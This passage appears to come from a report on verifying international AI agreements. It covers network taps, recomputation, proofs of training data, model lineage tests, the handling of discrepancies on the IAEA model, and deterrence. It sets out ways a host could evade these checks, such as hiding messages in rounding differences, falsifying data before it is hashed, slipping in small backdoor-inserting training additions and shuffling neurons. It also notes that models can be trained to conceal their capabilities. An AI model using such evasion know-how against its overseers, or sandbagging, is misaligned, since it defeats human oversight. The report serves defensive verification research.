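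A host could also try to bypass the taps by sending data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to stop them altogether. At one kilobit a second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years to leave the building, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The limit would therefore be better at preventing the removal of a large model than the removal of a short answer from one.

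Training also creates a practical difficulty because the group of chips behind a tap has to be large enough to work without constant outside communication. A few hundred chips may be enough to answer requests, but a large training run might need the whole cluster. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also considers taps on the traffic inside a data centre. These would record more of the training, but the internal links carry so much more data that the inspector might be able to capture only random samples.

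### How many records to check

The sampling rule for chips also applies to records. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, whether the site handled ten million requests or ten billion.

A small percentage of a data centre's requests can still be a large number. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 17 million. Sampling is therefore better at finding violations that need a lot of computation, such as training a large model, than at finding a single conversation about a weapon. Cankaya argues that sampling can still deter cheating, because a state that wants to keep its violations secret has to avoid detection every time.

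Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea behind the warhead comparison, might eventually replace the sealed environment. The host would prove that the declared model had produced the recorded answer, without revealing either. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the example fleet's requests were violations, a limit of just under 5 million violations a day.

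Cankaya extrapolates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares zero-knowledge proofs with two alternatives. Enclaves are fast but require trust in the vendor. Running the same job with several providers works if at least one is honest. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on either assumption, but they take much more computation.

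### Other plans

Cankaya's design relies mainly on network taps. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, instead propose six layers of verification, so that if a host evades one layer, another may still catch the host.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Supplier may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
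| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Total work done, for comparison with declared jobs | Needs separate trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and cyber operations | Other states may be unable to check it |

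They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The first three are not yet fully developed, and until research advances substantially, hosts could probably get around them. The layers may also be less independent than they seem. For example, the taps and the sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their data, so one flaw in those computers could weaken both.

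Harack and colleagues propose that the parties install purpose-built verification hardware in ordinary data centres and build a separate "mutually verified data center" for confidential checks. The principle behind such checks, as Lawfare explains it, is that one state runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the right program and data were used.

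This shared data centre would do much the same job as Cankaya's sealed environment. It would be easier to guard against leaks than a sealed environment in every data centre, because guards would have only one site to protect. However, hosts would have to send it sensitive data securely, whereas sealed environments would keep each host's data inside its own building.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Their names suggest that they roughly match the methods in the other plans. Interviews and audits are forms of oversight, cryptographic methods provide proofs, and taps and sensors are infrastructure. The paper also covers how to turn a broad policy goal into a claim that inspectors can check. It is meant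 to support dialogue between the two countries and does not commit either government to anything. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more testing.

### Pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are testing parts of these plans on real hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes both projects. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a method for checking whether a model produced a given output even if a second run gives slightly different numbers. Amodo is also working on tap design, power measurements and the memory-filling test.

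Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. According to Amodo, this team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company that chose its own tests could avoid the hardest ones.

In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a test site in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will contain any AI chips. Researchers could use it to test cables, power sensors and access controls, but they could not test recomputation without AI chips.

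Neither company appears to have published results from its pilot. Kimpson's experiment used a chip that Amodo hosted, but it tested current measurements, not the recomputation system. The pilots are therefore evidence that engineers are building the equipment, but they don't yet show that it works against a host that wants to cheat.

### Recomputation that does not match exactly

Running a computation again may not give exactly the same numbers, because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds huge numbers of values, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and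 how many requests it handles at once.

A small difference early in a reply can change a word, and every later word may then change too, so an honest host could fail the check. A dishonest host could also blame rounding for a real discrepancy or hide messages in the small differences.

The host could avoid this by fixing the order of the additions. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which fixes the order and uses more precise numbers than AI models often use. Language models run with Verde produced identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip. This is good evidence that exact matches are possible across different hardware, but the comparison covered answering requests, not a large training run.

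Cankaya's own approach reproduces the original order of operations instead of imposing a new one. The host would record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. A program that imitates the chip's rounding can then repeat the calculation on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program is a proof of concept and was not written for speed.

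The parties could also accept results that are close enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a protocol that requires an exact match for the hashes of stored data but allows a small error in recomputed numbers. It measures the size of the difference relative to the size of the result:

relative error = √(sum of squared differences) / √(sum of squared recorded values)

If the recorded values are 3.00 and 4.00 and the recomputed ones are 3.00 and 4.01, the relative error is 0.01 / 5, or 0.2 per cent, which is within a limit of 0.5 per cent. A looser limit causes fewer false alarms but gives a dishonest host more room to hide something. Exact matching removes that room, so it would be the better choice for rival states if it proves practical on a large scale.

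### Cost and the incentive to leave

Exact recomputation could be burdensome. Developers change their software often, and the sealed environment would need a working copy of every version. If developers also had to give up their fastest methods, they would have a strong reason to move important work to unmonitored hardware. The agreement would then cover mostly harmless work, which would bear the burden of recomputation.

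Cankaya replies that the expensive step applies only to a small sample, and that recording batch sizes need not slow the chips down. The cost of the taps is less certain. Cankaya's estimate assumes that the data crossing the edge of a data centre is no more than about 100 times the expected traffic from customers' requests and replies, and nobody has published a good measurement. The targets of 10 per cent and 1 per cent are design requirements, not results from a working system.

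Baker and colleagues would limit the burden by applying the rules only to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Smaller companies and most academic researchers could then ignore them. An agreement could also require all projects above that size to use monitored hardware, so that moving one to unmonitored hardware would be a violation. But inspectors would have to find the data centres that broke the rule.

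### Undeclared data centres

Inspectors cannot use taps or recomputation to check a building they do not know exists. The IAEA had the same problem with Iraq's undeclared nuclear plants, and a data centre may be harder to recognise than a nuclear plant. If each chip and its supporting equipment use about a kilowatt, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

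*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres into three groups. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, some need its permission, and others depend on rules for advanced hardware. A chip registry belongs to the last group. If it records the sale of 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors can find only 90,000, they have a reason to search for the rest, even if they do not know where to look. A registry would not help with chips that a state makes secretly.

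Baker and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers, with satellite images as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes could begin soonest because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal those people are to the government that built it.

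## Tracing training data and model versions

Recomputation can show that a data centre ran the declared program on the declared files, but not where the files came from. A developer could fill a folder called "hospital records" with papers on engineering viruses, and every calculation in the data centre's log would still be correct.

An inspector needs to know where the data came from, whether that data produced this model, and whether the model now in use is the one she examined. Each question needs its own evidence, because a host could use stolen data and still train the model exactly as declared.

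### Source records and licences

A dataset needs a custody record, as a container of plutonium does. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) recommends documenting a dataset's origin, every change to it, its owners, who had access and how they used it. The record normally includes a licence, which states how the owner allows others to use the data. Licences are a useful test of record-keeping, even if a treaty inspector may not care about copyright, because outsiders can compare the recorded licence with the original source.

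Public datasets often have missing or incorrect licence information. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to adjust language models after their main training. Over 72 per cent of the licences were missing on popular sharing sites. The team reduced this to 30 per cent by going back to the original papers and web pages, which held much of the information that the sites lacked. Of the licences the team analysed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, 66 per cent placed the dataset in a different category of use from the one its author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

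The initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Only a quarter had non-commercial licences, but over 80 per cent of the content came from sources with restrictions that the datasets' records omitted.

Two audits from 2026 followed datasets into models and then into applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 per cent of datasets labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse, lacked the text of that licence. Of the models trained on datasets with complete paperwork, only about 28 per cent kept the required notice. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to application and found that 62 per cent passed through at least one item with no declared licence. Only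 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have declared training data, so nobody can trace the rest this way.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four had done so by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) examined 29,000 dataset descriptions and concluded that voluntary documentation does not reliably provide the evidence regulators need. Large developers may keep better internal records, but outsiders cannot check them.

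### Signed manifests and content credentials

A data manifest lists the files in a delivery, with the hash, source, date and licence of each. The supplier signs the manifest. If a hospital signs a manifest for 800,000 scans and somebody later replaces one, the hash of the replacement will not match the one in the manifest.

Content credentials attach a similar record to a single photograph, video or document. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera that supports the standard can sign a picture when taking it, and an editing program can add a signed entry for each change. Some cameras and editing programs already do this, so content credentials are further along than most methods for verifying AI training. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and most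 existing files never had one, so a missing credential means little.

A signature shows who vouched for a file and, with an independent time stamp, when. It does not show that the contents are true or that the signer obtained them lawfully. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. If its distributor had signed a manifest listing that licence, the signature would have been valid even though the licence claim was false.

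### Hash trees

A host can commit to a dataset of a billion training documents by sending the inspector a single hash, rather than one for each document. To produce it, the host combines the documents' hashes into a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

Suppose a dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. The host hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, then hashes those two together to get the root. The inspector keeps only the root. To show that C belongs to the dataset without revealing the other three documents, the host gives her C, the hash of D and the hash AB. She hashes C, hashes the result with D's hash to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and checks that the result matches the root.

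Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to this proof. A dataset of 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) documents therefore needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 960 bytes.

If the host arranges the hashes in numerical order, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the inspector the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. This rules out only exact copies, because adding a single comma to a document changes its hash completely. Neither proof shows that anyone trained a model on the committed documents.

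### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that a model was trained on a given dataset. The host gives the inspector a transcript of the training run, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

If the host could choose everything in the transcript, it could easily invent one. It could even claim that the model started with its final weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and hardly changed. The method therefore derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself:

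seed = hash(hash of document 1, hash of document 2, …, random number)

The host picks the random number, and a public program turns the seed into starting weights and a shuffled order for the training data. The seed depends on that data, so changing one character in one document gives a different seed and an unrelated order. If a host trained on one dataset and later claimed another, its checkpoints would not fit the order produced by the claimed dataset.

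The inspector then replays selected segments of the run. She loads one checkpoint, trains it on the documents the host listed for that segment, and compares her result with the next checkpoint. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the parties agree on an acceptable error, measured relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

Replaying is expensive, so a cheaper test covers the segments that the inspector does not replay. A language model usually predicts text from its latest training segment slightly better than similar text it has never processed. The test uses the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error:

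memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on claimed documents

If the losses are 3.30 and 3.20, memorisation is the difference, 0.10. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the host says it used the documents, then slowly fade. If it doesn't jump, the host may not have used them.

To test the method, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step training run and simulated four ways of cheating.

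| How the host cheated | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memorisation of earlier documents after it |
| Hid that jump by inventing checkpoints in between | No rise in memorisation at the invented checkpoints |
| Skipped some of the declared documents | The memorisation test, using 1 per cent of the data |
| Added undeclared documents to one segment | Replaying that segment; the memorisation test found nothing |

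The new tests took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting replays. The memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia, a published family of models, and was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. This is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger than either.

Undeclared additions to the training data are the most serious weakness. The memorisation test cannot detect them because the inspector does not know which documents to test. A large addition can make the weights move unusually far, which helps her choose where to look, but a modest one may not. If the host adds a little data to one of 18 segments and she replays two at random, she has an 11 per cent chance of replaying the altered one. Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet detect small additions, such as those that insert a backdoor, which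 is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The host cannot hash these results in advance because they do not exist until training is under way. This is a large gap because reinforcement learning is now a major part of training leading models. Finally, the inspector needs access to the data, code and weights, and to hardware that can reproduce the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

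### Stronger records and harder attacks

Recording every update to the model, instead of saving occasional checkpoints, makes additions harder to hide. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a system that does this. The system keeps a signed chain that records, for each update, hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. It also replays about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random.

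Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, training took at most 19% longer than usual. The system detected, with near certainty, additions large enough to corrupt a model, which the memorisation test could not do reliably. The comparison is slightly unfair to Choi and colleagues, who had relied on replay to catch additions.

The chance of detection depends on how many updates the host falsifies. If 1 per cent of updates are replayed, the chance of missing all k false updates is 0.99^k, which is about 5 per cent for 300 false updates but 90 per cent for ten. A host that could achieve its aim in ten updates would therefore probably escape detection.

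The practical version also runs its signing program on the host's machine, and the program is protected mainly by scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the host cannot extract or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, their main use case, but it is risky when the host is a state with skilled engineers.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that replay matters more than statistical tests. Its detector, trained on the statistics of honest training runs, rated fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics as no more suspicious than honest ones, and only replay exposed the fabrications. Replaying five randomly chosen segments would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing a run in which half the segments are false, but only a 23 per cent chance if 5 per cent are false. The full system wrongly rejected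 up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the error rates may not hold for large language models.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm every training update without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because training is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second to prove each update to a 10-million-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update to a 2-billion-parameter model would take about three minutes, and a training run may have hundreds of thousands of updates.

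Other proofs are faster because they establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a host could prove that a committed model achieves a claimed score on agreed texts. This would help an inspector check a claim about what the model can do, but not which data it was trained on, because many datasets could produce the same score.

### Signed models and running models

A developer can sign a model the same way as a dataset, by hashing its files and signing the result. Software can check the signature before it loads the model, and changing even one weight will make the check fail. Open-source tools for this exist. But a host could keep the signed model on a disk for inspectors to examine and use a different model to answer customers.

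*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the model in an enclave, a protected part of a processor, during the examination and afterwards. If the enclave reports the same hashes for the code and weights each time, the inspector has evidence that the model has not changed. The paper warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

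The host could instead commit to the model's weights and every intermediate value the model calculates while producing an answer. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the inspector asks the host to reveal selected values and tests whether they are consistent. For example, she can recalculate one value from the weights and earlier values that feed into it. This is much less work than repeating the whole calculation, but it can miss errors in values she did not select.

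### Testing whether one model came from another

Developers often compress a model or train it a little further before releasing it. Either change gives the file a new hash, so the inspector cannot use the hash to tell a slightly modified model from a different one. Lineage tests instead compare the models themselves.

One such test compares how the neurons of two models, the units that perform their calculations, are arranged. Neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Similar neurons in two separately trained models should therefore end up in the same places only by chance, but a model derived from another usually keeps its arrangement. The test shuffles the neurons many times and checks whether the two models match much better in their actual arrangement than in the shuffled ones.

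Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 pairs of 21 published models using a test that correctly identified every related pair. The inspector can set the test's false-alarm rate. A host could evade the test by shuffling the neurons of a copied model. A second version is harder to evade because it matches neurons by their behaviour, but it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate.

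Comparing weights also fails if a developer trains a new model on another model's output, because the two models' weights may be completely unrelated. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) presents a test for this kind of copying in image models. In one experiment, the test identified all 64 models trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 64 models trained on real pictures. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 60 of every 1,000 models trained on real pictures, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but does not prove copying.

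### An undeclared dataset in a medical model

Suppose two states let a developer train a diagnostic model in a shared data centre on 10 million patient records from twelve hospitals. Before anyone hashes the records, the developer replaces 20,000 of them with papers on making viruses more contagious, labels the papers as case notes, and follows every rule from then on.

| Check | Why it finds nothing wrong |
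|---|---|
| Hash tree | The root already includes the papers |
| Developer's signature | The developer signed the false labels |
| Replay | The inspector trains on the same papers and gets the same result |
| Memorisation test | The model did train on every committed document |
| Compute balance | The chips did exactly the declared amount of work |
| Model signature and enclave | The model in use is the one that came out of the run |

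These checks correctly confirm that the model came from the committed dataset, but the developer falsified the dataset before committing to it, much as a host can make a false first entry in a ledger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

The hospitals could provide the missing evidence by each signing a manifest of its records' hashes before handing the records over. The inspector would then find 20,000 documents that match no hospital's hash. But the developer would probably remove patients' names and convert the records to a common format, which would change every hash. The inspector would then have to run the same cleaning program on the hospitals' originals and compare the results.

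She could also read a random sample of 1,500 documents. The papers make up 0.2 per cent of the dataset, so the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. She would need permission to read patient records, or a program that could read them in a sealed environment. She would also have to recognise that a paper on how a virus spreads did not belong in the dataset. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, might reduce the privacy problem. Once the host has committed to its data and model, an auditor can request the result of a calculation on them. She might ask how many documents mention certain viruses, though the developer could evade this search by avoiding obvious words.

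Questioning the model might reveal knowledge that patient records are unlikely to contain. But developers can train a model to conceal what it can do, so poor answers would not clear the developers. The people involved may be a better source, since somebody had to collect 20,000 papers and relabel them. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as ways to check declared work as well as to find hidden sites. Download logs or staff messages could support a witness's account.

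Publishing the dataset's hash earlier would help only if it were published before the records were swapped. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording dataset hashes in a permanent public log before training begins. The developer in this example could do so and still pass, because it swapped the records before hashing them.

The developer could also keep the papers out of the dataset by training a model on them at another site and starting the medical run from that model. If the agreement required training from scratch, Choi and colleagues' rule for the starting weights would expose this. But developers often build specialised models from existing ones, and Liu and Sharma's system does not check how the initial model was trained. If the developer claims to have started from a published model, the inspector can compare the initial model's hash with the published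 one's. If it started from a private model, she also needs that model's training history.

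## Deciding what a discrepancy means

If one hash in a model's training history does not match, the developer may have falsified a record, or a disk may have corrupted a file. Other discrepancies are just as ambiguous. A forklift can break a seal, and measurement error can keep a material balance from closing.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency, for example between an operator's records and what an inspector observes. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. The agency doesn't pursue a discrepancy that has an innocent explanation, but it treats a significant difference in a material balance as a possible anomaly.

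### The order of investigation

Inspectors can follow much the same order for a seal, a balance or a digital record.

| Step | Broken seal | Balance that does not close | Hash or recomputation that does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Photograph the seal, keep the pieces and fit a new one | Copy the books and ask the operator to hold shipments | Keep the stored data, the log entry and both results |
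| Repeat the measurement | Measure the contents | Weigh and sample the stock again | Hash or compute again on another machine |
| Check for equipment fault | Look for wear or poor fitting | Test the scales with a known weight | Test the memory and software |
| Ask the host | Who opened the container? | Did anyone forget to record some waste? | Did staff change the software? |
| Widen access | Check nearby containers and camera images | Examine pipes, waste and other buildings | Check related records and interview staff |
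| Report | State what remains unexplained | State the difference and its uncertainty | State which records failed and why, if known |

Inspectors preserve the evidence first, because questioning the host also warns it, and a dishonest host could use the time to replace a seal or rewrite a log. They seek wider access late in the process, because it costs more, exposes more secrets and may prove unnecessary.

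In Cankaya's design, a host that cannot produce data matching its hash fails the check outright. This is strict but fair, because the host confirmed the hash when the tap produced it and could have kept spare copies of the data. A recomputation that gives a different result leads only to an investigation, because the equipment may be at fault.

A second recomputation can expose a fault in the first one. If the fault was in the host's original calculation, the mismatch will remain, because the wrong answer is already in the record. Inspectors could then feed the model the recorded text up to and including the first wrong word. If the model produces the rest of the recorded text, a single error is a more likely explanation than a different model.

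An honest host should sometimes report a problem before inspectors ask about it. States must send the IAEA a special report if they lose more than an agreed amount of material, or if something unexpectedly changes the agreed seals or cameras. An operator whose forklift breaks a seal therefore has a duty to report it, and failing to do so makes the broken seal more suspicious.

Baker and colleagues suggest using a similar duty to work out who is responsible for an AI violation. A cloud company that reports a customer's forbidden training run is probably not an accomplice. One that says nothing may be, but its silence alone is weak evidence because it may have failed to notice the run.

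If the host's answer does not resolve an inconsistency, the Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit certain other locations to resolve it. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a place on a site they are already visiting. The state can ask for arrangements that protect its secrets, such as covering equipment, but these must not prevent inspectors from resolving the inconsistency. The agency usually reports the results of an inspection to the state within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them.

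### Three possible findings

Suppose an inspector finds a broken seal on container 17, which should hold 2.30 kg of plutonium. If she measures 1.30 kg and the camera shows someone removing material, she has evidence of diversion. If she measures 2.30 kg and the operator's explanation fits the camera images, she has found no evidence of diversion. If the camera was off and the operator refuses to let her measure the container, she cannot reach a conclusion.

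Even the missing kilogram does not prove diversion. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) defines diversion as using material covered by a peaceful-use commitment for a prohibited purpose, which under the Non-Proliferation Treaty means making nuclear explosives. A thief might have taken the plutonium, or a technician might have moved it to another container without recording it. Inspectors may need other evidence to show why the material is missing.

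A finding of no evidence is only as strong as the search behind it, so the IAEA words its yearly conclusions according to what it was able to check. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* for 2022, the broadest conclusion covers all nuclear material in a state, while a narrower one covers only material in selected facilities under safeguards.

Confusing the second finding with the third would reward obstruction, since a host could avoid a bad result by refusing access. Treating the third as proof of guilt would mean accusing the host after every long power cut. The IAEA's rules avoid both mistakes. Its glossary lists failure to meet a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason", and the standard safeguards agreement lets the agency's governing board act without first proving diversion if inspectors cannot verify that none has occurred.

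AI inspectors would need the same distinction. Cankaya describes a protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Separating "unsure" from "error" is useful because ambiguous evidence may call for a human inspector, while a software failure calls for a repair.

### The cost of false alarms

Cankaya expects a monitoring system to screen millions of AI workloads a day. Suppose it checks five million a day, and one in every million produces a false mismatch. Inspectors would face five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If each took one inspector two days to resolve, the alarms would occupy about 17 inspectors full time. If the system also caught five genuine violations that year, about one alarm in 370 would be real.

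The parties could agree to treat up to 2,000 mismatches a year as faults. If faults cause an average of 1,800 mismatches a year, random variation would typically move the yearly total by about 42, the square root of 1,800, so an honest host would almost never exceed the limit. But a dishonest host could usually add 100 mismatches and stay below it. In Cankaya's example fleet, which answers 17 billion requests a day, five million daily checks would cover one request in 3,400, so those 100 mismatches would correspond to about 340,000 violations.

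A better approach is to repeat every failed check automatically and have people review only the failures that remain unexplained. Cankaya wants engineers to test the system before deployment to learn which faults are common and what causes them. Inspectors could then look for mismatches that do not fit the usual pattern, such as 50 in one month from a single customer. This would help, but a capable state could build a copy of the system and practise making violations look like ordinary faults.

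Compute balances can also produce false alarms. To keep a host from hiding work, an inspector may assume that its chips ran very efficiently. Suppose she assumes 50 per cent utilisation for the 10,000-chip site described earlier, but an honest host achieved only 40 per cent. The host would have to explain 2.6 × 10^24 operations that never took place. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates and helping hosts reach the assumed efficiency, though they acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival.

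False alarms can waste time and damage an agreement. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger. But if inspectors routinely excuse mismatches, a host has less reason to fear detection.

### The covert adversary

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) argued that many companies and governments might cheat but fear the embarrassment and loss of reputation if they are caught. They fall between the two groups for which cryptographers had mostly designed systems, people who follow the rules and attackers who will do anything.

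These systems guarantee that honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor, but they do not prevent all cheating. In one protocol, the first party prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the second opens all but one to check them. With ten copies and suitable settings for the protocol's other parameters, the deterrence factor is about 90 per cent. This is the same idea as taking apart a random selection of monitoring devices, and it takes much less work than making cheating impossible.

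Cankaya applies this model to AI agreements. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a state values a secret training run at 100 units and would lose 400 if other states punished it. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 120 units, which is enough to deter the state. If the state thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being punished after detection, the expected penalty falls to 60 units and the state expects to gain by cheating.

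A powerful ally can weaken deterrence even more. If the ally would block punishment nine times out of ten, the expected penalty is 40 units even when detection is certain. That is less than the 100 units the state gains by cheating, so better sensors cannot deter it. Taking away the gain might deter it, for example by shutting down the data centre before the run finishes. The state would then gain the 100 units only if it escaped detection, so a detection rate above about 71 per cent would be enough.

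These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure the gain reliably. Scher and Thiergart assume that states may see very large benefits in violating an AI agreement and may spend billions of dollars to evade verification. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept almost any penalty. The model also does not cover a government that openly leaves the agreement.

Allies can also prevent an inspection from starting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have not used their right to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator was backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could help, but the system would need a low false-alarm rate, and the violator's backer could still block any punishment.

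Evidence that outsiders can check would make a violation harder for the violator and its allies to deny. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that a party who catches a cheat under Aumann and Lindell's basic model may be unable to convince a judge. Its proposed protocol also produces a certificate of the cheating, which the accuser can publish without revealing its own data and which a dishonest accuser cannot forge. Signed records could serve a similar purpose in an AI agreement, though an ally might still protect the violator.

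### Restoring lost knowledge

Inspectors lose their continuous record when someone breaks seals or removes cameras, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains. They may be able to establish a new baseline, but only if they have access. After North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne traces and seismic data.

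In a store of sealed containers, inspectors can measure the contents again and fit new seals. A working plant is harder to check because the amount of material may have changed. Suppose a 25-megawatt reactor ran for 200 days without monitoring. At full power it would have made about 5 kg of plutonium, but its operating records show that it averaged 60 per cent power, at which it would have made about 3 kg.

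Inspectors could compare those records with the coolant data and take samples of the fuel. If the sample measurements agreed with the records and had an uncertainty of 10 per cent, the new baseline for that plutonium would be 3 kg, plus or minus 0.3 kg. Inspectors should record the uncertainty as well as the amount. Otherwise, later inspectors might mistake an error in the baseline for a loss of material.

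A new measurement cannot show everything that happened during the gap. Somebody could have emptied a container and refilled it with similar plutonium from an undeclared stock. If the container held a component from a dismantled warhead, inspectors could confirm that it still held weapon-grade plutonium but might never again be able to confirm that the plutonium came from that warhead.

Even a short gap in monitoring can matter for AI, because a 100-gigabyte model could leave through an unmonitored 10-gigabit-per-second cable in 80 seconds. Inspectors could later count the chips, check their signed replies and fill their memory with random data to remove any hidden model. They could also recompute the work the host reports and compare the total with electricity records. But they would have no hashes from the time of the gap, so the host could have written its log afterwards. Nor could any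 test of the building show whether a copy of a model existed elsewhere.

### Who decides

At the IAEA, inspectors and analysts establish the facts, and governments decide how to respond. A group of specialists evaluates all the information about a state, and internal committees review the group's findings. The director general reports to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

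If routine access is not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection. It consults the state immediately and, if the state agrees, may gain access to more information or locations. The board can demand urgent action, but inspectors cannot force their way into a building. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, so even if the IAEA reaches a finding that one of them dislikes, that member may still be able to protect itself or an ally from punishment.

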